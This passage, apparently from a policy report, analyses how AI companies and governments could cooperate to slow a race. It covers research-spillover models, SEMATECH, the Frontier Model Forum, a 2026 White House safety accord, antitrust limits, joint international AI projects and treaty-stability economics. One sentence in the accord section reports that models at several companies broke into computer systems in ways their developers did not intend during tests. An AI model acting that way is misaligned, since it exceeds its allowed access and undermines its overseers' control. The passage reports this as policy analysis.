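Published safety findings have a high β, so the model suggests that companies deciding separately will do too little safety research and that a joint programme would produce more. The case for a joint programme is stronger if one company's safety work also lowers the risk of an accident that would hurt its rivals, an effect the model leaves out.

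Secret methods for making AI more capable have a low spillover rate, β. If companies set their budgets for this work jointly but each kept its results private, they would do less of it than if they set their budgets separately. This collusion would harm customers, but people worried about the race would welcome the slower pace. The model can't be used to weigh that harm against the benefit of slowing down, because it doesn't include the risk of catastrophe.

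Sharing the results reverses the effect. Two partners that run one laboratory and share all their results have a β of 1. Under the formula for joint decisions, each does 0.40 of research and benefits fully from the other's 0.40, so its unit cost falls by 0.80. Two firms working separately, with a β of 0.2, each cut their unit costs by only 0.32. A joint laboratory for capability research could therefore speed up AI development unless the partners also agreed on a limit.

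If the partners share all their results but each chooses how much to contribute, each contributes only 0.14. Costs then fall by 0.29, slightly less than when the firms worked separately and kept most of their results secret.

### The test of SEMATECH

Rival American chip makers formed SEMATECH, a joint research consortium, in 1987, when they were losing ground to Japanese producers. Its 14 early members included Intel, IBM, AT&T, Motorola and Texas Instruments. Its budget was about $200 million a year, of which the US Department of Defense paid just under half (Irwin and Klenow, 1996, *High-tech R&D subsidies*).

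Several of SEMATECH's rules made free-riding harder. Each member had to pay 1% of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. Manufacturers that developed equipment with the consortium's help couldn't sell it to non-members for a year, and only members could license the consortium's knowledge for two years. These rules made the results a club good. Non-members and equipment makers objected fiercely, and SEMATECH suspended the equipment rule in late 1991.

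SEMATECH's members limited its work to manufacturing methods. It neither designed nor sold chips, so members could keep their product designs to themselves. It admitted only American-owned companies and turned away Hitachi's US subsidiary in 1988.

Irwin and Klenow consider two ways SEMATECH could have changed its members' research spending. Committing them to more research with large spillovers should have raised it, by at most $100 million a year, while letting them share results instead of repeating one another's experiments should have lowered it.

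One study compared SEMATECH members with non-members, using the accounts of 71 chip companies from 1970 to 1993. It found that membership reduced research spending by 1.0 to 1.8 percentage points of sales. A reduction of 1.4 points amounts to about $300 million a year, or 9% of research spending in the sample. The spending figures include members' payments to SEMATECH, so spending in their own laboratories fell by more.

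Irwin and Klenow conclude that SEMATECH's members were avoiding duplicating each other's work. SEMATECH could buy and test a new machine once, instead of every member doing so. Intel, which paid about $17 million a year, believed it had saved $200 million to $300 million through better production.

Free-riding could also explain a fall in spending. Flamm and Wang point out in *SEMATECH Revisited* that a joint venture lowers total useful research if members can choose how much to contribute and rely on the others, but raises it if they fix their contributions together, as in the example with β = 1. SEMATECH combined the two arrangements, because its members paid for common projects together and competed on the rest.

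Flamm and Wang add that even a firm commitment can reduce research if spillovers are small, as it does in the model at β = 0.2. The fall in spending is therefore not enough to identify its cause. Measuring how much the members learned would be a better test, but Irwin and Klenow's productivity estimates are too imprecise to help, and their sample includes only six of the 14 members.

Less duplication still seems the better explanation for what happened inside the consortium. Members had to pay to stay in. When the government subsidy ended in 1996, the remaining members paid more than before, which they were unlikely to do for research they didn't value.

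Free-riding by outsiders is more likely. Flamm and Wang cite a study of share prices in which non-members seemed to benefit somewhat from SEMATECH's technical announcements. Three members left in 1992 and 1993, complaining that the consortium had moved from developing advanced processes to giving grants to equipment makers. The better equipment eventually reached everyone, so a company could leave and still buy it.

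SEMATECH decided in 1995 to work with foreign companies on equipment for larger silicon wafers, and it reorganised as International SEMATECH in 1999. By the time Flamm and Wang wrote, five of its 13 members were foreign.

### What AI companies share through the Frontier Model Forum

The closest equivalent in AI is the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body through which companies exchange warnings about distillation. Its members in 2025 were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Felstead, 2025, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*). The Forum has a fund for independent safety research and, since March 2025, an agreement under which members voluntarily share information. Felstead found very few public details of how the sharing works.

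The Forum does less than SEMATECH did. Its voluntary exchange spreads safety findings that members already have but doesn't oblige them to produce more. The exchange could even reduce research, because a company that expects to receive its rivals' findings has less reason to pay for its own. Dues tied to revenue, like SEMATECH's, would solve this better than asking companies to share.

In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. Felstead sees the restriction to public models as a weakness. Testing a model before release would give its developer time to fix any problems, but it would also give a competitor an early look at the model.

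### The calls for pacing and the White House Accord

None of this slows any company down. Employees of frontier companies called for pacing AI development in July 2026, and company leaders did so in September, but these calls left each company free to choose its own speed.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed an agreement on safety checks, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the company signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia. The list does not include Microsoft or Amazon, which belong to the Forum, or any Chinese developer.

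The Accord contains four commitments but no dates. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that in early December the companies agreed on deadlines with the administration's AI task force.

| Commitment | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor models' abilities and behaviour | Roadmap by 31 December 2026, minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
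| An internal team that checks whether the controls work | 31 December 2026 |
| An independent external auditor or evaluator | Hired by 31 December 2026 |
| An independent board committee that oversees the results | Meeting planned by 31 January 2027 |

The controls cover risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons. They should also stop models from breaking into computer systems in ways their developers didn't intend, as some did during tests at several of the companies. The signatories will meet regularly to agree on safety standards.

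The Accord creates no legal duties and sets no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies would be "policing each other", according to *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026). In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) sums up the terms as self-policing, pressing ahead and projecting optimism.

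Companies will find it hard to police each other. The Accord doesn't require them to publish their audit results, and Stan reports that the auditors have no deadline. A company that hires a lenient auditor can therefore claim the same credit as one that hires a strict auditor and spends heavily on fixing the problems the auditor finds.

Gan finds that even strict audits would not change the incentive to speed up, because they affect neither the prize for arriving first nor how much of the shared danger each laboratory takes into account. Writing the four commitments into law would make them binding, but each laboratory could still choose its speed.

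Audits could also reduce the risk by making safety research more effective. If the same effort produced 25% more safety knowledge and the laboratories kept to their old speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But as with higher safety spending, the laboratories would race harder. They would raise capability research from 50% to 61% of their computing power, and the risk would fall only to 66%.

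The model doesn't measure how well the audits would work, so it gives no reason to abandon them. An auditor who catches a dangerous AI system before release would be worth having however fast firms develop AI. The same auditors might also be useful for checking compliance if companies or governments later agreed to limit the speed of development.

### How competition law treats cooperation

An agreement on speed would also carry a legal risk. The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They usually treat agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output as illegal *per se* (in themselves), so good intentions are no defence.

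Felstead applies these rules to AI, using four versions of a pause that the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett had proposed:

| What the companies do | Likely legal position |
|---|---|
| Carry out research together | Rule of reason, usually lawful |
| Share safety findings | Probably lawful, but riskier if they reveal prices or release dates |
| Pause separately, with no agreement | Little risk |
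| Sign a contract to pause together | Considerable risk of being illegal *per se* |
| Let a shared auditor's findings trigger a pause by all | Risky, though a court might apply the rule of reason |
| Pause because a law requires it | Lawful |

US antitrust law has protected joint research since 1984, three years before SEMATECH began. Under what is now the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts must apply the rule of reason to joint research contracts. Partners that notify the government in advance can also limit any damages to the actual loss rather than triple that amount. The protection doesn't extend to agreements that restrict the supply of a product, so Felstead doubts that it covers a pause.

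d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model supports treating research and sales differently. If the two firms also set their output together, they do even more research at β = 0.8 (0.38 each), but total output falls to 0.84. That is below the 0.88 they would sell with no cooperation at all. Joint research can help customers, while joint control of sales takes the benefit away.

Under antitrust law, a company may slow down alone, though it could lose its lead, but it takes a legal risk if it asks its rivals to promise to slow down too. In a stag hunt, each side needs that promise before it will hold back. The Sherman Act also covers trade with foreign nations, so an American laboratory might face the same risk if it made the agreement with a Chinese one.

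### Exemptions and the risk of protecting incumbents

The case for an exemption rests largely on uncertainty about what the law allows. Felstead expects most joint safety work to survive a legal challenge, but a company may avoid it anyway if a lawsuit could cost more than the work is worth. In 2024, Anthropic asked regulators to clarify which kinds of safety cooperation were legal. That December, the US competition agencies instead withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, in place since 2000.

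New guidelines would be the quickest remedy but would give limited protection, because private companies and state governments can also sue and a new administration may change its priorities. The old guidelines offered research partners some certainty if at least three independent groups were doing similar work. Felstead thinks a similar test would probably not help frontier laboratories.

Congress could give companies stronger protection from competition law. A 2015 law already lets them exchange information about cyberattacks without breaking competition law. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a similar exemption for exchanging information or assistance to prevent risks from frontier models. Felstead supports this and would also amend the research law to permit pauses. Companies would have to link a pause to a specific danger, limit its length and let others review it.

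The main objection is that exemptions could protect the companies that already lead. AI is a concentrated industry, and a pause lets the leaders save on research while they keep selling their existing models. In the example with β = 0.2, jointly cutting research raised both firms' profits at their customers' expense. A court would find it hard to tell whether companies had made such an agreement for safety or for profit.

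Leaders could also use shared standards against smaller rivals. SEMATECH is a mild example, because its minimum fee of $1 million was a heavier burden for companies with sales below $100 million, some of which said they couldn't afford to join. If the Accord's signatories set audit standards that only very large companies could pay for, they could keep out newcomers without discussing prices. Gan also mentions concern that the signatories' regular meetings could cause problems under competition law.

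This objection is much weaker against an exemption for safety information. Sharing a dangerous flaw doesn't require companies to discuss prices or sales, and smaller developers would benefit if they could join the exchange on equal terms. A pause is harder to justify because its purpose is to restrict development, and that restriction could harm customers. Felstead's conditions would help, but they don't specify who decides whether a danger is serious enough.

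If a government ordered the pause, companies wouldn't need an exemption, and the order would also bind domestic developers that had refused to sign. Large companies might still lobby for rules that suited them. An American order couldn't stop developers in China, who could use the pause to catch up.

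## A joint international project to build advanced AI

The governments of the countries most likely to race each other could build advanced AI together in a laboratory they jointly own, so that a pause in one country would not help developers in another. They would share the cost of research and decide together how fast to proceed, so each member would be less tempted to let the others pay for research or to press ahead while the others pause.

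Members would first have to agree on who pays, who votes, who holds the model weights, who may use the result, and whether members may run rival projects. The last of these determines whether the project ends a race or adds a competitor to it. In Gan's model, a joint laboratory that simply joined the race would raise the risk of catastrophe, and a merger that left two rivals would remove only part of the risk. A single project would have no rival to beat and would take into account all the danger it created, so it would choose the same pace as the common rule in Gan's model would set. In Polborn's model, extra competitors can make a race safer, but a developer with no rivals still gains nothing by being reckless.

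### How CERN, ITER and Intelsat shared costs and control

People often call such a project a "CERN for AI", after the physics laboratory near Geneva. Two other precedents are ITER, a fusion reactor under construction in southern France, and Intelsat, which ran the first global satellite network.

| | CERN | ITER | Intelsat under its 1964 rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | In proportion to national income | EU about 45%, six other members about 9% each | Members invest, and pay for the service they use |
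| Votes | One per member | Unanimity on the largest questions, otherwise weighted | Weighted by use, with 60.1% for the United States |
| Contracts | Mostly by price | Members build most of the parts themselves | In proportion to investment, if price and quality are competitive |
| What members get | Jobs, contracts and a say in the research | The know-how from the whole project | Satellite service, profits and technical information |

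Twelve European states founded CERN in 1954, when particle accelerators were becoming too expensive for small countries to build alone. Germany pays about a fifth of the budget but has one vote, the same as the smallest member. CERN publishes its results, so a country that wanted only the knowledge could stop paying and still get it. Members stay largely for benefits that outsiders don't get. For example, CERN can let a company from a member country whose firms have won few contracts match a slightly cheaper bid. In 2009 Austria's science minister announced that the country would leave to save money, but scientists protested, and the chancellor reversed the decision within two weeks.

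CERN's largest machine, the Large Hadron Collider, ran about 500 million Swiss francs over budget and started in 2008 instead of 2005. ITER has had much worse overruns and delays. Its members make about 90% of their contributions in components instead of money, because each wanted its own industry to learn how to make the important parts. Six of them made superconductors for the same set of magnets. In 2022, ITER had to plan repairs to sections of the reactor's main vessel because their edges didn't match well enough to weld.

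ITER's members planned in 2006 to spend about €5 billion and start the reactor in 2016. Most estimates of the cost now exceed €20 billion, and the 2024 schedule has research beginning in 2034. No member has left, partly because the agreement barred withdrawal for ten years and requires any member that leaves later to pay its share of construction costs. An AI project with delays like these would fail, because a laboratory even one year behind would no longer be at the frontier.

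Intelsat was much faster. The United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries founded it in 1964, and its communications satellites reached every continent by 1969. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), from Forethought, a group that studies the transition to advanced AI, considers it a promising precedent because satellites, like AI, were mainly a commercial technology.

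Intelsat weighted votes by expected use, which gave the United States a majority because it made the most international telephone calls. Fourteen kinds of important decision also needed 12.5% of the votes from other members. Canada, Japan and Australia together had only 8.5%, so the United States needed some European support. If the members still disagreed after 60 days, the extra share needed for budgets, contracts and launches fell to 8.5%, so Europe could delay these decisions but not block them forever. In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously.

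The United States got these favourable terms by promising to renegotiate them. New rules in 1973 capped its vote at 40% and took management of the system away from the American company COMSAT. Intelsat's members also didn't accept a ban on rivals for long. The 1973 rules made it easier for them to set up regional networks. Those networks, and later undersea cables, competed with Intelsat until its members privatised it in 2001.

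Forethought acknowledges that AI differs from satellites in ways that make a joint project harder. Governments paid for much of the early satellite research and controlled every rocket, while private companies own nearly all the chips used for AI. Armed forces also had their own classified satellites, so sharing a telephone satellite gave away few military secrets. By contrast, the same AI model can help a company find faults in its own software and help an army find faults in an enemy's.

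### Five designs for AI

The proposals for AI borrow from these precedents. They differ most in how they treat rival projects.

| Design | Who decides | Who holds the weights | Who may use the result | Rival projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory like CERN | Members, with one vote each | The laboratory, until it publishes them | Everyone | Allowed |
| US-led partnership of allies and companies | The United States, after consulting the others | The project, and perhaps licensees in member states | Members first | Allowed, but last in line for new chips |
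| "Intelsat for AGI" | Members, by weighted vote | Founders, each with an encrypted part | Members, and countries that don't race | Banned for members above a size limit |
| Single global project | All member states | The project | All member states | Banned everywhere |
| Middle-power consortium | Members, usually with companies | The consortium, or everyone | Members, or everyone | Allowed |

A laboratory like CERN would be the simplest to set up, and it could work well for safety research, which members would want to publish anyway. It would do little to slow a race, because Gan's result that full publication slows development holds only if every leading developer publishes. A public laboratory that published alone would give its private rivals more to work with. CERN can also be open because particle physics has few military uses.

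### Projects led by the United States

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, the Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield proposes that the United States build frontier AI with its allies and the leading companies. The partners would share the cost of a data centre large enough for the project, which could be hundreds of billions of dollars. The United States needs its allies' help because Taiwanese factories make the most advanced chips using Dutch machines, and Canada and France have cheap electricity.

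Belfield thinks the US government would reject any voting rule that could produce deadlock or leave it in the minority. He therefore expects it to make the decisions after consulting its partners, whose main protection would be the threat to leave. His model is the F-35 fighter programme, in which three tiers of partner differ in how much technology they get, their rights to bid for contracts and their place in the queue for aircraft, depending partly on what they pay. The programme is notorious for delays and overspending.

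The partnership wouldn't forbid rivals, but chip makers would sell their newest chips to the project first, and perhaps eventually to nobody else. This fits with Belfield's separate plan for an agreement on chip exports. Companies could join the project, build smaller models or adapt the project's models. The project could end the race among American companies, but it would also replace perhaps four frontier projects with one, controlled by a single government.

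Allies have reason to want more than consultation. Britain and Canada contributed research and scientists to the Manhattan Project, but after the war the United States denied them access to the atomic bomb it produced. The United States also has reason to be wary, because Klaus Fuchs, a British citizen on the project, was perhaps the Soviet Union's most important spy there. Belfield would put the data centres in the United States under American security, which would protect the model weights better but leave the allies more dependent on it.

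Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) would give the allies firmer rights. It proposes nine founders: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. The United States would own 52% of the project, and the other eight would share 15%. Other governments and companies could buy 23%, though companies would have no votes. The last 10% would go to countries that don't train frontier models.

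The United States, with its 52%, could make most decisions alone and block any it opposed. Major decisions, such as deploying a model or releasing its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the support of six of the nine founders. If all the equity carried votes, the founders together would have 67%, just over the two-thirds required, so if even one of them objected, the United States would need votes from outside the group.

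Half the data centres would be on American soil, where the US government could seize them. As a safeguard, the leaders of every founding country would have a switch to shut the data centres down. Each founder would also hold an encrypted part of the weights, and six founders would have to agree before anyone could unlock the weights. Forethought proposes this only "if technically feasible". A computer has to decrypt weights to use them, so whoever controls the servers might still find a way to copy the model.

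Members would promise not to train models above a set size outside the project, but they might later leave. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* recommends four months' notice for leaving a treaty that limits AI training, because the fastest builders have completed a frontier data centre in about that time. The notice period is meant to let members respond if a non-member starts to catch up, but it also means a member could start racing four months after deciding to.

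The main advantage of Forethought's design is that a project far ahead of everyone else could slow down at dangerous moments without losing its lead. To get that far ahead, it would train models with perhaps three to ten times as much computing power as companies would otherwise use. Forethought accepts that this would bring advanced AI sooner. If China kept developing its own AI, the project might only have sped up the race.

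China has little reason to give up frontier AI on these terms. In return, it could become an ordinary member, but not a founder. It would get trade, access to some models, promises that members wouldn't use AI against its sovereignty, and a share of the free 10%. If every country qualified, that share would be just under 1% of the project. China could buy a larger share, but the United States would keep its majority.

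Belfield argues that China would fear a joint Western project less than a purely American one, because a government can't easily keep plans for a surprise attack secret when several allies are involved. That seems right, but the more relevant comparison may be with today's competing companies. A coalition that owned the best model and bought up the best chips could look more threatening than any one of those companies.

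### Middle powers building their own

American allies might also build a project without the United States. They have recent evidence that relying on it is risky. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreigners from two of its models, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the order.

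On 2 December 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) with the European Commission. The Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026) describes a laboratory that combines public computing power with private investment. EFAI is a non-profit project with €800 million of private commitments over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026). Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports initial funding of more than €1 billion, with work expected to start in the second quarter of 2027.

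The €800 million is very little money for frontier AI. Brookings expects five American companies to make more than $700 billion in capital investments in 2026, much of it for AI, and at that rate they would spend €800 million about every twelve hours. EFAI's public computing power will help, but at this size the laboratory is more likely to reduce Europe's dependence in a few areas than to change the speed of the race.

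Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, estimates that a true frontier project for American allies would cost about $500 billion, according to a podcast summary by Tom Reed. He sees it as a last resort if the United States restricts access to its models. In *The Moonshot*, Leicht writes that nobody proposing such a project has worked out how to protect it from American coercion and voters' anger at the same time.

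Brookings says such coercion could include new licence conditions on advanced chips. Japan's Noetra project, which has 44 investors and is developing models for robots and industry, plans to use about 27,500 chips from the American company Nvidia. A European laboratory would also be vulnerable to such coercion unless it found other suppliers.

A consortium also has to stop its own members from free-riding. An article in the Taipei Times (2025) proposes an "Airbus for AI", a laboratory named after the aircraft maker that European governments created to compete with Boeing. Airbus sells its aircraft, but the laboratory would give its models away. The models would be public goods, so a country that paid nothing would get the same ones as a country that paid billions. Chinese developers already offer strong open-weight models for free, which weakens the case for paying.

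A joint project could give its members benefits that outsiders don't get, as CERN does. These could include data centres, jobs and contracts, but governments would fight over them. Brookings reports that European states already compete over where to put computing power, whose company will lead and who will pay. Dividing the work among sites can also slow it down. In one experiment that Belfield cites, spreading the training of a small model across sites made it take 1.7 to 2.3 times as long.

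Sharing computing power is an easier first step, since members can divide up the hours and shut out anyone who doesn't pay. McLauchlan (2026) reports in *Canada to join European supercomputer program, collaborate on tech priorities* that Canada agreed in October 2026 to join Europe's supercomputer programme. Belfield points out that allies could also use a credible independent project as leverage to demand better terms from Washington, though Japan, South Korea and Taiwan rely on the United States for their defence and might not risk it.

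### A single global project and the Baruch Plan

Unlike these designs, a single global project would stop a race between the United States and China if it worked. In 2023 the researchers Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, which would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would ban advanced AI development elsewhere and share the benefits of the consortium's work.

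If both rivals owned the project, neither would need to beat the other or have reason to attack the project for fear of being excluded. Forethought acknowledges that a UN-led project would be more legitimate than its own design and more likely to include China, but it prefers a coalition of democracies because a global project would be harder to set up, would require concessions to authoritarian governments and could deadlock in the Security Council. A worldwide monopoly would also leave nobody able to compete with its owners or resist them if they abused their power.

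In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a similar plan to the United Nations, for an International Atomic Development Authority. The authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic energy, from uranium mining onwards, and inspect the rest. No great power would be able to veto the punishment of a country that broke the rules. The United States would stop making atomic bombs and give up those it had, but only once the system of control was working.

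The Soviet Union wanted the steps in the opposite order, starting with a ban on the bomb and the destruction of existing weapons. It also refused to give up its veto, since it expected the United States and its friends to outvote it. Under the American plan, Soviet scientists would have had to stop work before they had a bomb, while the United States kept its own bombs for years. The Soviet Union had already started a bomb programme, with help from Fuchs and other spies. In December 1946 the UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan then stalled in the Security Council, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

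The same dispute over who moves first could arise with AI. China would have to stop its own projects while American companies still had the best models, or the United States would have to hand those models to an authority that China partly controlled. The smaller gap between the countries might help, because a lead of some months is worth less than a nuclear monopoly that Americans expected to last for years. But AI is harder to control than uranium was, because a country that secretly copied the project's weights would need only computers to use them.

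### When the owners disagree

Even friendly owners will disagree about what is likely to happen. One government may expect a new model to pass its safety tests while another expects it to fail. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) asked how an AI system with several owners should weigh their interests when their beliefs differ. They looked for efficient policies, meaning those where no change would make one owner better off without making another worse off, with each owner judging by its own beliefs.

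An efficient AI system with several owners can give each owner's interests a fixed weight if the owners have the same beliefs, but it must adjust the weights if their beliefs differ. After each observation, the system multiplies each owner's weight by the probability that owner had given to the observation, so owners who predict better gain influence.

Suppose two owners each start with a weight of 50. The first thinks a model has a 90% chance of passing its test, and the second thinks 30%. If the model passes, multiplying each owner's weight by their probability gives 45 and 15, or 75 and 25 when rescaled to total 100. If it fails, multiplying by 10% and 70% gives 5 and 35, or 12.5 and 87.5 when rescaled.

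Both owners should like this rule beforehand because each expects an average weight of 68.75, although they can't both be right. The first calculates it as 0.9 × 75 + 0.1 × 12.5, and the second as 0.3 × 25 + 0.7 × 87.5.

Critch and Russell illustrate the benefit with a robot that divides a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. Alice is 90% sure the cake is red, and Bob is 90% sure it is green. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to whoever is right about the colour, each expects 27. No robot that gives fixed weights to their interests can give them both that much. Critch and Russell hope that arrangements like this will make joint ownership attractive enough for countries to choose it over racing.

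Critch and Russell note that the owners have to remain willing to keep the deal once they know who has won the bet. If the model in the example passed a second test at the same odds, the weights would move to 90 and 10. A government with a weight of 10 would have good reason to leave and build its own system, and no court could make it stay. A state might also try to rig the tests. A state that had called an event impossible would permanently lose all its influence if the event happened.

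I doubt that states would accept the rule in this form. Intelsat's members did let power shift between them, but they negotiated the change, and the largest member went from 60.1% to a cap of 40%. This rule could take an owner from half to a tenth. Governments might accept a version with a floor on each owner's weight, such as 30. Each owner would then expect to gain less from its bet, but the loser would have more reason to stay.

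## Offering access to AI in return for commitments

Few countries would hand their best laboratories to an international project. A leading country could ask less of others, offering them access to its AI if they limit their own development or enforce safety rules. This would be a conditional form of benefit sharing, which *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) defines as efforts to support and speed up other countries' access to what AI produces.

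### Why agreements on restraint stay small

The economist Scott Barrett explained in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) why a treaty may attract few members even when every country would gain from it. He was writing about pollution, but his reasoning applies to any restraint that also benefits countries that refuse to take part.

In a simple model with ten identical states, a state that holds back on AI loses 2.5 units and gives every state, including itself, a benefit of 1 unit from lower risk. No state holds back alone, because it would lose 2.5 and gain only 1. If all ten hold back, each ends up with 10 − 2.5 = 7.5.

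No court can force a state to join an agreement or stay in it, so an agreement lasts only if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. When a member leaves, the others keep holding back only if doing so still benefits them as a group, which requires at least three remaining members.

| Members | Each member gets by staying | A member gets by leaving |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | 0, because the other two stop |
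| 4 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 7 | 4.5 | 6 |
| 10 | 7.5 | 9 |

Only a three-member agreement is stable. A fourth member would save 2.5 and lose only 1 by leaving, since the other three would carry on. The seven outsiders get 3 each, six times as much as each member, and the ten states together get 22.5 out of a possible 75.

Barrett found that a treaty can attract many countries, but mostly when cooperation brings little benefit. If each state gives up 6.5 by holding back, instead of 2.5, the stable agreement has seven members, because members of a smaller group would lose more than they gained. But even if all ten states joined, each would have a net gain of only 3.5.

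### Adding a reward for members

Now suppose that members also get a club good worth g, which they can keep from outsiders. Without this good, a state gains 1.5 by leaving any agreement with four or more members. Once g reaches 1.5, that gain disappears and all ten states stay.

A smaller reward can backfire by shrinking the agreement from three members to two. If g is 1, two members would carry on without the third, because each would still get 2 − 2.5 + 1 = 0.5. The third therefore does better by leaving, since it gets 2 instead of 1.5.

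The economists Carlo Carraro and Domenico Siniscalco proposed in the 1990s that governments link environmental agreements to cooperation on research. Countries benefit from cleaner air whether or not they join, but members can keep research results to themselves. This gives outsiders a reason to join and do their share to cut pollution.

William Nordhaus suggested penalties instead. In the example, a penalty of 1.5 on outsiders has the same effect as a reward of 1.5 for members. *Climate Clubs* (2015) describes a "climate club" whose members agree on a minimum carbon price and charge a uniform tariff on imports from non-members. Nordhaus simulated 15 world regions and found that no stable agreement achieved much without penalties, but small tariffs could hold a large coalition together. A higher carbon price needed higher tariffs.

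AI access has an advantage over money as a reward because it can cost the supplier less than it is worth to the recipient. If one of the ten states gave the other nine 1.5 each in cash, it would spend 13.5 to gain 7.5. Access to an AI model could also be worth 1.5 to each recipient but cost only 0.3 to supply, since the developer has already paid for the research. The supplier would then spend 2.7 and keep 4.8, more than the 3 it would get by staying outside an agreement among three others.

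Real states differ, however. Lesotho would give up almost nothing by promising not to build frontier AI, and its promise would make almost nobody safer. China would give up a great deal, so it would want a much larger reward, but an American government that feared for its security would be least willing to give China one. These bargains are therefore easiest to strike with the countries whose restraint matters least. They may still be useful with countries that host data centres, supply equipment to chip factories, resell chips or could later become frontier developers.

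### "Chips for Peace" and a treaty on chips

Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who works on AI policy, applied the idea of a club to AI in *Chips for Peace* (2024). The title refers to "Atoms for Peace", President Eisenhower's 1953 offer to share civilian nuclear technology. O'Keefe proposes that the United States and its allies form a coalition whose members commit to regulating frontier AI at home, sharing the benefits of safe systems widely, and using controls on chips and cloud computing to stop non-members from undercutting them.

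O'Keefe's coalition combines a reward with a penalty, because a country that stays out loses both help and access to chips. The sharing also compensates members for the burden of regulation. But the coalition doesn't necessarily slow AI down, since its members could follow every safety rule and still race each other.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield proposes two institutions with separate functions. He models the first on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes civilian nuclear technology and checks that countries don't divert it to weapons. An International AI Agency would likewise help members with skills, computing infrastructure and joint projects, and it would set safety standards and monitor compliance.

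The second institution, a Secure Chips Agreement, would give countries a reason to accept the agency's standards. Only countries whose regulation the agency had certified could import the most advanced AI chips. Governments would start with a registry that gave every such chip its own number, and later add random audits and security features on the chips.

Belfield thinks chips are easier to control than nuclear equipment because fewer companies make them. Each item on the international list of sensitive nuclear goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making an AI chip have only one to three. But this advantage could shrink, because China is developing its own chip industry, and a country that can supply itself has less to lose by refusing to join.

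The plan also assumes that computing power will continue to drive AI progress. If better algorithms let a developer reach the frontier with far fewer chips, a country could stay outside the agreement and still build dangerous systems. Belfield accepts that this would greatly weaken the case for his institutions. He also expects them to take years or decades to build, and governments can reverse the early steps. In January 2025, President Trump revoked one of these steps, the 2023 US executive order that required developers to report their largest training runs.

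### What a leader could share

Dennis and colleagues divide benefit sharing into three approaches: sharing the resources for building AI, access to finished systems, or the income from AI. These differ in how easily the leader can withdraw them and how much they help a recipient build its own AI.

| What the leader shares | Examples | Can the leader withdraw it? | Helps the recipient build its own AI? |
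|---|---|---|---|
| Resources | Chips, data, training methods, specialists | Rarely, after delivery | Yes |
| Metered access | Use of a model on the leader's servers | Yes, immediately | A little |
| Open weights | A model that anyone can download | No | Yes, by adapting it |
| Income | A share of profits or taxes, stakes in AI companies | Future payments only | Only if the recipient spends it on AI |

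Non-members can use open-weight models too, so these models can't serve as a reward for membership, and they reduce the value of other rewards. If the leader's best model is worth 4 to a country and the best free model is worth 3, access to the leader's model adds only 1, which is too little to keep the ten states in the agreement. Chinese open-weight models are only a short time behind the leading models, which limits what the United States can demand in return for access to its own.

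Dennis and colleagues raise the objection that benefit sharing may be redundant if AI spreads quickly through ordinary trade. Most countries can already use the main chatbots. Poorer countries may still lack computers, reliable internet connections and skilled staff, so help with these could be worth more to them than a discount on a better model. Belfield describes a French proposal for a "1% AI" mechanism to pay for computing infrastructure in developing countries.

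Metered access to AI is the easiest reward to withdraw from a country that breaks its promise, but Dennis and colleagues warn that powerful states could also use benefit sharing to pressure weaker ones. Recipients may prefer their own chips after an American order led Anthropic to suspend two models in June 2026. The leading country can't easily take chips back if a recipient starts using them to train a forbidden model.

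Some offers also change the balance of power between the leader and the recipient. Offering cheaper medicines or monitored use of an older model is benefit sharing in the narrow sense, and it leaves the leader about as far ahead as before. Offering unmonitored access to the leader's best model, or a vote on whether to deploy it, is power sharing and would reduce that lead. A large enough gift of money could count as either.

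A state that stops its own frontier programme gives up future power as well as income, so lower prices for an American model would not compensate China for depending on the United States. China would probably want some control over the most advanced systems, which an American government would find much harder to give than lower prices.

### Why a promise to share later is hard to believe

The largest benefits of AI may come only after someone has built a very advanced system, so a leader may want to offer rivals a share of them in return for restraint. But once it has built the system, the leader may have no reason to keep that promise.

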